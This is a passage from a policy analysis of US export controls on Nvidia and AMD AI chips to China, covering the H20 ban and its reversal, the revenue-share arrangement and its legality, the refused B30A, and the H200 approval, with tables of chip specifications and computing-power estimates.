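| Sales lost up to July 2025 | $10.5 billion | 875,000 | 131,000 | 1.04 million |

These figures are rough. The total leaves out most of January 2025, which falls between the two periods, but the number of chips sold in 2025 would be lower if customers paid more for the upgraded version.

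The lost sales would have increased the stock of H20s by a little over 60 per cent. IFP had warned that the pending orders would more than double the stock, but it counted all $16 billion of orders, and Nvidia had probably delivered some of them by April.

IFP also said that the orders were more than six times the size of Colossus, the cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips that the American company xAI had built in Memphis, but this compares only the number of chips. In calculating speed, 1.33 million H20s equal about 200,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus. In memory bandwidth, they equal about eight Colossuses. The orders were therefore much less alarming for training models than for running them.

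### The argument over restricting an inference chip

Supporters of a ban argued that the controls dated from before reasoning models and reinforcement learning made inference more important to AI development. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* made this argument when it seemed sales would continue.

ChinaTalk gave another reason to act quickly. It estimated that export controls take one or two years to have their full effect, because buyers keep using the chips they already own. The delay is longer for inference, since older chips remain useful for it when they are too slow for training. Each H20 that arrived before a ban could therefore serve a Chinese company for years.

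ChinaTalk acknowledged that China already had large stocks of older Nvidia chips that were good enough for much inference, and that its developers were unusually good at making inference cheap. A ban on the H20 could therefore slow the growth of China's inference capacity but not remove it.

Estimates of the H20's performance also differed. IFP repeated the claim that it was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, which is true only when memory bandwidth is the limit. Nikkei Asia put the H20's inference capability at only 20 per cent of the H100's, close to the 15 per cent that the chips' calculating speeds imply.

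IFP also argued that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have gone to a better chip for an American buyer. This was a fair point about future production, but it did not apply to the finished H20s that Nvidia had to write off.

Nvidia's arguments were mainly about market share. Huang told investors in May that China was a $50 billion market "effectively closed to US industry". He said half of the world's AI researchers were there, and the company whose chips they used would be well placed to lead in other countries. He also said that China would develop AI with or without American chips, and that protecting Chinese chipmakers from competition would only make them stronger. Kress noted that the previous administration had approved the H20.

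Supporters of the ban cared about how fast China would progress in AI, even if it would have AI either way. Gregory Allen of CSIS had written earlier in the year that even extremely aggressive controls could not be expected to give the United States a lead of more than a year or two (quoted in Lim, 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*). The case for the ban therefore depends on whether a lead of that length justifies the lost sales.

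The two sides also disagreed about how soon Chinese chips could replace the H20. The historian Chris Miller told Feng and Allyn that China could not make enough chips and was "critically reliant" on Nvidia's. IFP agreed, while Nvidia and several analysts expected the ban to speed up Huawei's progress. These views are compatible, because a ban can cause a shortage at first and still help Huawei later.

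Marc Einstein, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Lim that any trade deal between the United States and China would probably include chip controls.

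## July and August 2025: H20 sales allowed again for a share of revenue

The ban lasted about three months. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced on its blog that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had assured it that licences would be granted. AMD also expected to resume sales of its MI308 chip. The April licence requirement stayed in force, but officials now intended to approve applications. In August the two companies agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales.

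Nvidia had sold only about $60 million of H20s under the new licences by late January 2026, mainly because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them.

### From the assurance to the first licences

Colette Kress told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that officials began reviewing licence applications in late July. Jensen Huang met President Trump at the White House in the first week of August and agreed to hand over a share of the revenue, according to press reports cited by DW. The Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences on Friday, 8 August. TrendForce (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that this was two days after the meeting and that AMD received approval at the same time.

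*Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) made the terms public on 10 August, citing a person familiar with the agreement. Trump confirmed them the next day and said he had first asked for 20 per cent, according to *We negotiated a little deal* (Associated Press, 2025).

The payment was 15 per cent of revenue rather than profit, so the government would receive $1,800 on an H20 that sold for $12,000, whatever the chip had cost to make. Nvidia still had good reason to accept, because it had already written down its H20 stock and keeping 85 per cent of the price was much better than leaving the chips unsold.

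### Explanations for the reversal

The H20 had not changed since April, when the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Trump now called the chip "obsolete", Fortune (2025) reported.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the H20 was part of the trade deal that covered magnets. Strong magnets use rare earth metals, and China had restricted exports of several of these metals in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the ban as a negotiating chip that the United States had used in talks with China in Geneva and London. The timing fits this explanation, since the London talks took place in June, and Marc Einstein had predicted that a trade deal would include chip controls. But getting magnets from China would not reduce the risk that the US government had cited in April.

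Others credited Nvidia's lobbying. Huang had pressed the administration for months, and he met Trump shortly before the July announcement and again in August. The August meeting is better evidence of his influence, because Nvidia had waited more than three weeks for the promised licences and got them two days after the meeting. Even so, the meeting may only have settled the share of revenue Nvidia would pay, since Trump had already decided to allow the sales.

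Huang argued publicly that China should keep using American technology. He wanted the "American tech stack" to become a global standard and compared it to the dominance of the dollar, according to ABS News Service's *Nvidia Says U.S. Has Lifted Restrictions on A.I. Chip Sales to China* (2025). Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to adapt it before they can switch to Huawei's. Lutnick said more bluntly on CNBC that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology while keeping its best chips from them.

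Whether sales create lasting dependence is disputed. In any case, Huang was already making a similar argument in the spring, so the argument does not explain why the administration rejected it in April and accepted it in July. The trade talks explain the change better, although lobbying may have helped get the H20 included in the bargaining.

None of these explanations requires a payment. Trump explained the 15 per cent by saying he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something" in return for the licences. Reason (2025) reported that Bessent called the arrangement "the model and the beta test" and could imagine using it in other industries.

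### The constitutional bar on export taxes

The Export Clause in Article I of the US Constitution forbids the government to put any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a US state. It binds Congress as well as the president, so Congress could not fix a violation by passing a law.

The Supreme Court has read the clause broadly. It ruled against a tax on insurance for goods bound for export in *United States v. IBM* and a fee on exports passing through US ports in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (Fortune, 2025). The Congressional Research Service also cites an older decision against a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany shipped cargo. In each case, the Court treated a tax on something closely tied to exporting as a tax on the exports themselves.

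The clause does not protect exporters from general taxes. The Court once upheld a tax on corporations' entire net income in a suit brought by a company that was mainly an exporter. The government can therefore tax Nvidia's profits from China along with the rest of its profits. But the 15 per cent applied only to sales of particular chips to China. The Tax Policy Center concluded that it was in effect an export tax, although neither the companies nor the administration called it one.

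The government may also charge exporters a user fee for a service it provides to them. Courts look at whether the charge roughly matches the exporter's use of the service, and they are sceptical of charges that rise with the value of the goods. At 15 per cent, Nvidia would owe $150 million on $1 billion of H20s and $1.5 million on $10 million, although officials might spend about the same time reviewing each application. The Cato Institute raised the user-fee exception while arguing that the arrangement was probably unconstitutional.

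### The statutory bar on licence fees

The second legal problem is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of BIS's authority, bars the bureau from charging a fee "in connection with" a licence application.

Unlike the Export Clause, this rule does not depend on whether the payment is a tax. It applies if the payment counts as a fee and is sufficiently connected to the application. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the rule, so it is uncertain whether the payment meets these conditions. However, the words "in connection with" are broad, and the payment applied to exactly the sales that the licences allowed.

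Former officials questioned the arrangement's legality within days. Thea Kendler, who helped run export controls under President Biden, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process. Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser, asked whether the arrangement was part of the licensing process that began with the April letters to Nvidia and AMD. If it was, the bar on fees would apply more clearly.

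Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, adds a separation-of-powers argument. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, the Supreme Court distinguished fees that recover the cost of a service from charges that raise general revenue. Only Congress can impose taxes, and it had not authorised the revenue share. Trump's remark about paying "us as a country" supports her case because it describes a contribution to the Treasury, not the cost of reviewing applications.

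### Defences of the payment

Wealth Professional's *Trump secures 15% revenue share from Nvidia, AMD* reports that US officials described the arrangement as voluntary. A voluntary contribution would not be a tax. But Lowenkron and Sasso's source said the companies agreed to pay in order to get their licences, and Trump described the same exchange, so Nvidia and AMD could refuse only by giving up the sales.

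Bessent defended the revenue share by saying the H20 no longer raised a national security concern. That addresses the complaint that the government was selling permission to do something dangerous. But the government had justified the licence requirement by citing a security risk, and if that risk had gone, officials could have lifted the requirement and let Nvidia sell the chips freely. Keeping the requirement and charging for licences makes the payment look even more like a tax.

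A better defence against the constitutional objection is that Nvidia's suppliers make the H20 in Taiwan and ship it from there. The Export Clause covers goods exported "from any State", and Dong acknowledges that some cases limit it to goods leaving US soil, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The defence would be weaker for the H200, which the January 2026 rules require to pass through the United States on its way to China. The defence also doesn't address the statutory bar on fees, which covers any licence under the act, including those for chips made abroad.

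The government could also ask judges not to intervene in a matter of national security, and the act shields BIS from most ordinary court review. Dong argues that courts can still intervene when an agency plainly violates a specific prohibition, and that a challenge to the payment would not require them to second-guess technical judgements about chips. The statutory objection therefore seems the stronger of the two for the H20, although no court has tested it.

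### Who could sue

Nvidia and AMD were the obvious plaintiffs, but they had little reason to sue, because if they won, the government could respond by refusing the licences.

Dong, who works for an advocacy group that promotes lawsuits over technology risks, argues that many others could sue. Trump's statements suggest that he would not have allowed the licences without the payments. Anyone harmed by the licences could therefore blame the payments for the harm. Her candidates include:

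- Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which would face more competition
- cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers
- American AI companies whose Chinese rivals would get more chips
- other chip buyers who would face higher prices or longer waits
- states that tax Nvidia's profits, which the payments would reduce

The Congressional Research Service was less confident and said it was uncertain who would have the right to sue. Low sales in the following months also made it harder to show that anyone had suffered much harm. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued over the later H200 arrangement, but they asked only to see company records.

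### An expectation without a regulation

The government had still not published a regulation requiring the payment when Nvidia reported its results in late August. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the three months to 27 July said that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. The company warned investors that any such request could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

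In November, Nvidia repeated in its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the three months to 26 October that no regulation required the payment. It now described the expected share as "15% or more" and said it might be unable to pass any of the cost on to customers if the government made the payment compulsory.

Nvidia had licences and a publicly announced price for them, but no published rule set out when to pay or how to calculate the amount. The lack of a rule also left opponents without a regulation to challenge. For the H200, the government instead collected its 25 per cent as an import tariff.

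### Beijing's response

On 31 July, before Nvidia had received any licences, the Cyberspace Administration of China asked the company whether the H20 had features that would let someone track it or turn it off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had built-in vulnerabilities. It told investors that the questions followed proposals in the US Congress for mandatory features in chips, and had discouraged Chinese customers from buying.

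China had some reason to worry about future chips. Nvidia itself warned that the US government might require mechanisms to track chips or slow them down, and that these could make systems less secure. But a proposal for later chips was not evidence that the H20 contained such a mechanism.

In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's "addicted" remark had offended some of China's leaders and encouraged the campaign against the chip. If so, the administration had weakened its own strategy by explaining it in public. China already wanted self-reliance in chips, so it had little reason to cooperate with a plan to keep it dependent.

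On 15 September, China's market regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions China set when it approved the company's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Nvidia had sold weaker chips in China to comply with US export controls, and the regulator considered this unfair discrimination against Chinese customers, for which Nvidia faced penalties.

Two days later the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for China with graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. When Nvidia announced the H20's return in July, it had also announced an RTX Pro chip for China that it called "fully compliant" with US rules. The newspaper said some companies had planned to buy tens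 of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds, and it described the order as stricter than the earlier guidance on the H20.

Beijing's decision to stop purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D as well suggests that it wanted to move buyers to Chinese chips more generally. The suspicion of tracking devices had centred on the H20, and the 15 per cent payment did not apply to the new chip. Nvidia's November filing supports this reading. In it, the company said that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and had restricted them from "purchasing, importing, or using" Nvidia's data centre products, including those designed to comply with US controls.

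China also had a less direct way to exclude Nvidia. One government agency had endorsed standards for new and renovated data centres that cover a chip's computing performance per watt and the ratio of its computing performance to its memory bandwidth. The H20 has high memory bandwidth for its computing performance, which makes it good at inference but would put it at a disadvantage if the standards set a minimum for that ratio.

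### What the permission yielded

Nvidia told investors in August that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical problems eased, and more if orders grew. It left these sales out of its official forecast. Actual H20 sales that quarter were about $50 million.

Like the earlier table for deliveries before the ban, this one converts sales into chips and H100-equivalents at about $12,000 per chip. The figure for the last quarter is the roughly $60 million total in Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for the year to 25 January 2026, minus the $50 million. Both numbers are rounded, so sales that quarter could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about $20 million.

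| Quarter ended | H20 sales to China | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 (sales before the ban) | $4.6 billion | 383,000 | 57,000 |
| 27 July 2025 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 26 October 2025 | about $50 million | 4,200 | 625 |
| 25 January 2026 | about $10 million | 800 | 125 |
| Total under the August licences | about $60 million | 5,000 | 750 |

The 5,000 chips added less than half a per cent to the roughly 1.4 million H20s that Nvidia had delivered before the ban. Running together at 40 per cent utilisation, they would take nearly 11 years to complete the 10²⁶ FLOP training run described earlier. They are more useful for inference, because together they have as much memory bandwidth as about 6,000 H100s, but this is still tiny compared with the existing stock. These conclusions would hold even at half the price, when Nvidia would have delivered only 10,000 chips.

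The US government's 15 per cent share of $60 million would also have been small, at $9 million. It would have been $300 million to $750 million if Nvidia had sold as much as it thought possible in a single quarter.

Nvidia earned far more from H20s outside China, selling about $650 million of them in the quarter to July to one customer that did not need a licence. It had argued in the spring that the chip had no market outside China, so the sale suggests that its estimate of the ban's cost was somewhat too high. The sale also let Nvidia reverse $180 million of its earlier write-downs.

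Beijing's pressure on buyers is more likely than US restrictions to be the main cause of the shortfall in China, because Nvidia had chips ready to ship and Chinese companies had tried to buy about a million H20s earlier in the year. The restrictions still explain part of the shortfall, since the licences covered only certain products and customers. Kress told investors in November that large orders had never materialised, and she blamed competition in China as well as geopolitics. Nvidia wrote in that month's filing that it could not offer a competitive data centre chip for China that both governments would approve.

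## Autumn 2025: the refused Blackwell chip for China

In August 2025, while Beijing was steering companies away from the H20, Nvidia was seeking approval for a much stronger replacement, the B30A. It was a cut-down version of the B300, Nvidia's best chip at the time. In November the White House refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A in China.

### From a remark to a refusal

President Trump confirmed the 15 per cent arrangement on 11 August but ruled out a deal over Blackwell, which he called "super-duper advanced" (The National, 2025). He said he might approve a weakened version, and MNI's *Huang In Talks w/Trump Admin On Selling Blackwell Chips To China* quotes his suggestion: "take 30% to 50% off of it".

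About a week later, Reuters described a chip that fitted this suggestion, with half the B300's raw computing power (*Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20*, 2025). Nvidia hoped to send samples to Chinese customers in September. Jensen Huang confirmed that he was offering China a successor to the H20 (Kurtenbach, *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*, 2025).

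The B30A exceeded the limit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described on CNBC. He had said the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, but that "fourth best is where we've come out that we're cool". When CNBC asked him about the new chip, he said Huang was surely pitching it to the president, who would decide.

Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. Five days earlier, the Institute for Progress published *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which argued against approval. It suggested that Beijing might be blocking purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D to gain leverage for the B30A in the coming negotiations. Trump said before the meeting that he expected to discuss Blackwell with Xi, and afterwards said they had not.

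On 6 November, The Information reported that the White House had told other federal agencies it would not permit B30A sales. According to Business Recorder's summary of the story, *US to block Nvidia’s sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), several Chinese customers already had samples, and Nvidia was changing the design in the hope that the White House would reconsider. Nvidia said it was not in active talks about selling Blackwell to China (de Sa-Mota, 2025, *Nvidia says no active talks on selling Blackwell chip to China*). Huang warned that the refusal could let China pull ahead in AI (The Decoder, *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*).

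The White House could stop the B30A by leaving existing policy in place, without a new rule or letter. The H20 had been below the thresholds of the 2023 rule, but the B30A was so far above them that it already required a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse.

### Specifications

Nvidia never released the B30A, so its specifications come from press reports and from halving those of the B300. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

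| | H20 | H200 | B30A (reported) | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 296 | 1,979 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit speed | none | none | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 141 | up to 144 | up to 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Price (US$) | 11,500 | 24,000–30,000 | 22,500 | 53,000 |

The memory sizes and 4-bit speeds of the two Blackwell chips are based on TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China*. The prices are the ones used by IFP, whose price for the B300 is well above Epoch AI's figure of about $40,000.

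IFP called the B30A more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. That figure compares the chips' TPP, which for Blackwell chips is based on 4-bit speed. Speed at 8 bits is probably still the better guide to most training, and by that measure the B30A would be 7.6 times as fast as the H20 but only 14 per cent faster than the H200. It would also read data from memory more slowly than the H200.

### Why half a chip at half the price is nearly as good

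Two B30As together match one B300 in speed, memory and memory bandwidth, and large training runs already divide the work among tens of thousands of chips. If each B30A costs half as much as a B300, a developer can buy twice as many for the same total price. The extra cost comes from everything else each chip needs, such as cables, switches and a place in a server.

BIS had anticipated this workaround in 2023 when it added performance density to its criteria. Cutting a B300 in half halves both its TPP and its circuit area, so its performance density stays the same.

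IFP estimated how much more a B30A cluster would cost than a B300 cluster with the same total speed and memory bandwidth. It had no server prices for either chip, so it used the ratio of server price to chip price for older chips. An H200 server with eight chips costs about 10 times as much as one H200, and an H20 server about 13 times as much as one H20. These multiples give estimated prices of $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server. Two B30A servers would therefore cost 1.1 times as much as the B300 server they replace.

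| Item | Share of B300 cluster's cost | Cost with B30As, relative to B300s | B30A cluster, as share of B300 cluster's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.10 times | 78% |
| Network | 19% | 2.00 times | 38% |
| Energy | 10% | 0.83 times | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 124% |

IFP rounds the extra cost to about 20 per cent, which it thinks Chinese state subsidies could easily cover.

The extra cost is sensitive to the prices assumed. A B30A at $22,500 costs 42 per cent as much as a B300 at $53,000. If Nvidia had charged exactly half the B300's price, the extra cost would be 39 per cent. With a B300 at $40,000 and the B30A still at $22,500, it would be about 50 per cent. However, the multiple of 13 is probably too high for a chip that costs twice as much as an H20, because the rest of a server costs much the same whichever AI chips it holds. A lower multiple would reduce the extra cost. ByteDance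 or Alibaba could afford a cluster even at 50 per cent extra.

The estimate also leaves out a disadvantage in inference. A 72-chip Blackwell system built from B30As would have the computing power of only 36 B300s, so two B30As would not always replace one B300 for large mixture-of-experts models.

### Computing power with and without B30A sales

IFP also estimated how the computing power that the two countries acquired in 2026 would compare. It expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000, converting chips by TPP. It also assumed that US buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China. With no sales to China and no smuggling, the US advantage would be:

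6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 = 31 to 1

In the most cautious sales scenario, China buys B30As equal to 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output, the same as China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. Chinese buyers would gain the equivalent of about 1.1 million B300s, nearly seven times what Chinese chipmakers would supply.

The ratios also depend on whether chipmakers could produce more to meet Chinese demand. If they couldn't, each chip sold to China would mean one fewer for buyers elsewhere.

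| What China acquires in 2026 besides its own chips | US advantage if production can expand | US advantage if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips, 4% of planned US output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| B30As, 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| B30As, 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |

In the most extreme scenario, every American AI chip company sells to China, production cannot expand and 45 per cent of the industry's revenue comes from Chinese buyers. China would then acquire 1.1 times as much computing power as the United States.

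The figure of 31 is the least realistic in the table, because it requires perfect enforcement. The smuggling scenario assumes that the same share of US output is smuggled as in 2024, when an estimated 140,000 chips reached China illegally. Smuggling has continued since then. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found servers on offer for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. Such a large mark-up suggests smugglers can't supply nearly as many as Chinese companies want.

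Converting chips by TPP also favours the United States, because it counts Blackwells at their 4-bit speed. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as a fifth of a B300 by this measure, but is a third as fast at 16 bits. Counting Chinese production at 16 bits would lower the ratio from 31 to about 19. With cautious B30A sales, the ratio would fall only from 4.0 to 3.7, because most of China's new computing power would come from Nvidia.

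The sales scenarios assume that Beijing would let companies buy the chips. IFP expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia to be short-lived because domestic chipmakers could not meet demand. The tiny H20 sales that followed are evidence against that prediction, although the B30A would have been more attractive.

All these ratios cover only one year's new chips. IFP cites an estimate that the United States had about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China in 2025. Cautious B30A sales would therefore have kept the overall gap about the same, while a ban would probably widen it.

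### How far behind each chip was

There are two ways to measure how far a chip lags behind Nvidia's best. The lag by release date is the time between the two chips' first volume shipments. A cut-down chip takes the date of the chip it derives from, since otherwise a new design for China would count as up to date. The H20 has the H100's date, and the B30A has the B300's. The lag by performance is the best chip's speed or memory bandwidth divided by the other chip's.

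For the end of 2026, the right chip to compare with is Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, because the evidence suggests it is shipping in volume. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system had shipped. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, reported that the system was running at five cloud companies, although Nvidia gave no shipment count. The best evidence of volume is the $20 billion of Rubin revenue reported by Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue for the quarter, though older chips still bring in most of it.

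The table dates the H100 to the last quarter of 2022, the H200 to the second quarter of 2024, the B300 to the third quarter of 2025 and Rubin to the third quarter of 2026. Its figures for Rubin, 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, are the specifications Nvidia announced before shipping.

| Chip and decision | Compared with | Lag by release date | Lag in 8-bit speed | Lag in memory bandwidth |
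|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, approved August 2025 | B300 | 2¾ years | 15 times | 2.0 times |
| B30A, refused November 2025 | B300 | none | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| H200, approved December 2025 | B300 | 1¼ years | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| H20, end of 2026 | Rubin | 3¾ years | 59 times | 5.5 times |
| B30A, end of 2026 | Rubin | 1 year | 7.8 times | 5.5 times |
| H200, end of 2026 | Rubin | 2¼ years | 8.8 times | 4.6 times |

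When the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia's best chip was the B200, which had begun shipping in late 2024. The H20 was about two years behind it by release date and 15 times slower, the same speed gap as in August.

The B30A and the H200 are almost equal in 8-bit speed, but their release dates are more than a year apart. A limit based on chip generation could therefore explain why the White House refused the B30A and approved the H200 a month later, whereas a limit based on 8-bit speed could hardly explain it.

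The B30A's speed and price were also reasons to treat it as the greater concern. It would be nearly four times as fast at 4 bits as the H200 is at 8 bits, and the price IFP gave for it was lower.

By Lutnick's ranking, the H200 was third when Trump approved it, behind the B300 and B200. It has since fallen to fourth because Rubin now ranks above it.

### Blackwell "in two or three years"

In November 2026, Trump told Fox News in Shenzhen that in two or three years, if he were still in office, he would say "go ahead" to Blackwell sales to China, because Nvidia would "have something else" by then (*Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*, 2026). His term ends in January 2029, so a later president might have to make the decision.

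Less than two weeks later, a reporter asked Trump whether China should have Blackwell products. "No, not to Blackwell," he answered, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). The two statements are compatible if the second was about current sales, but neither is formal policy. Congress is negotiating over the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to bar such sales. The bill may become part of the annual defence package, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026).

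Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its next generation, Feynman, in 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). If Blackwell sales began at the end of 2028, the B300 would be about three years behind Nvidia's best chip by release date. That is more than twice the H200's lag when Trump approved it, so his timetable for Blackwell is stricter than the one he applied to the H200.

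### A fixed-lag rule

Trump's remark was about one generation of chips, but the same reasoning could become a general rule letting Nvidia sell each chip to China a set number of years after its release. With a three-year lag, China could buy the B300 in 2028, Rubin in 2029 and Rubin Ultra in 2030. With a two-year lag, it could buy each of these a year earlier, and Feynman in 2030.

The existing thresholds stay the same, so the gap between what China may buy freely and Nvidia's best chip grows with every release. Under a fixed-lag rule, the limit would rise each year, and the gap would equal Nvidia's improvement during the lag. From the H200 to Rubin, 8-bit speed grew about 2.6-fold per year. At that pace, Nvidia's best chip would be about 7 times as fast as the one on sale in China under a two-year lag, and about 18 times as fast under a three-year lag. China's total gain in computing power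 would depend on how many chips it bought.

Such a rule would let companies plan ahead. The H20's status changed twice within four months in 2025, and a published schedule would leave less to bargain over. The rule would also be harder to design around, because halving a B300 reduces its speed without changing its generation. Nvidia could keep selling older chips in China, and Chinese developers would have a reason to keep using its software.

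The most serious objection is that a lag limits the quality of the chips but not their quantity. As in the B30A calculation, a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work, but this may be less of an obstacle in China, which has several times the generating capacity of the United States, according to IFP. A rule meant to preserve a lead in total computing power would therefore also need to limit the number of chips sold.

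A lag rule also doesn't account for the chips' absolute capability. In the 2022 controls, the government cited uses such as weapons design, and a chip remains just as useful for these after Nvidia releases a faster one. The rule would make a stronger chip available every year unless the government stepped in.

The rule would also follow Nvidia's release schedule, regardless of Chinese chipmakers' progress. A three-year-old Nvidia chip could still be far better than anything made in China if Huawei improved slowly, but if Huawei improved quickly, the rule could block sales that would add little to what Chinese companies could already buy at home. In August 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party proposed a different moving limit to the Commerce Department, based on the best chips China could mass-produce itself.

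## December 2025 and January 2026: the H200 approval and its conditions

On 8 December 2025, a month after the White House refused to allow sales of the B30A, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The United States would receive 25 per cent of the revenue, up from the 15 per cent agreed for the H20. According to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers would get the same terms. The deal excluded Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips. Trump did not say how many chips Nvidia could sell or on what conditions. BIS set the conditions in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026.

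### Why officials chose the H200

Officials saw the H200 as a compromise, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Trump did not want to sell Blackwells, but officials believed that selling China nothing would help Huawei. The failed H20 sales also influenced them. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that some in the White House saw Beijing's rejection of the H20 as a win for Nvidia's Chinese rivals. They hoped the H200 was strong enough for Beijing to let companies buy it.

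Trump also concluded that the sales carried less security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, with Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwells. They also expected Huawei to make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

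John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China (2025), disputed this reasoning in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He accepted that one CloudMatrix outperforms one NVL72. At the 16-bit speeds given earlier, the CloudMatrix's 384 Ascend 910Cs perform 289 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 162 quadrillion for the NVL72's 72 B300s, but Huawei needs more than five times as many chips. Moolenaar argued that a country's total computing power matters more than the speed of one system, and that China was short of chips. He also cited a finding that critical parts of the 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea, and doubted that Chinese factories could replace them in large numbers.

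His objection is serious, because linking chips together doesn't increase their number. The officials' argument therefore depends on their production forecast. If Huawei could make several million 910Cs a year, the H200 would add much less to what China already had.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, justified the approval by saying that selling "lagging" chips would take market share from Huawei. Within a week of the announcement, he conceded that Beijing had understood this and was not allowing the purchases (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

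### Objections in the first week

Hours before Trump's announcement, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network that smuggled H100s and H200s to China. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), seven Democratic senators pointed out that the department had called such chips the "building blocks of AI superiority". Licensing lets BIS choose the buyers, which it cannot do with smuggled chips, but the department had described the chips as a danger in Chinese hands generally, and several likely licensed buyers were leading Chinese AI companies.

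Three Council on Foreign Relations experts raised different objections in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said the approval effectively ended the policy of keeping as large a lead over China as possible. Zongyuan Zoe Liu argued that China would learn that the United States backs down under pressure, which would weaken future controls. Michael Horowitz thought Beijing might turn down the H200 and demand Blackwell chips.

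ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, also defended the decision. It argued that the US ban had been giving China what it wanted, and that the H200 was a good chip but no longer one of America's best.

### Which chips qualify

The January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moves a chip to case-by-case review only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which a chip comes under the strictest control. BIS seems to have chosen the TPP limit to fit AMD's MI325X, which falls just below it and which BIS named alongside the H200.

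The next day Trump imposed the 25 per cent tariff, which covers a narrower set of chips. The annex to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) defines two small ranges of TPP and bandwidth, one around the H200 and one around the MI325X. The table's MI325X figures come from these limits.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings | Within a tariff range |
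|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | yes | no |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | yes | yes |
| MI325X | 20,800–21,000 | 5,800–6,200 | yes | yes |
| B30A | 30,000 | 4,000 | no | no |
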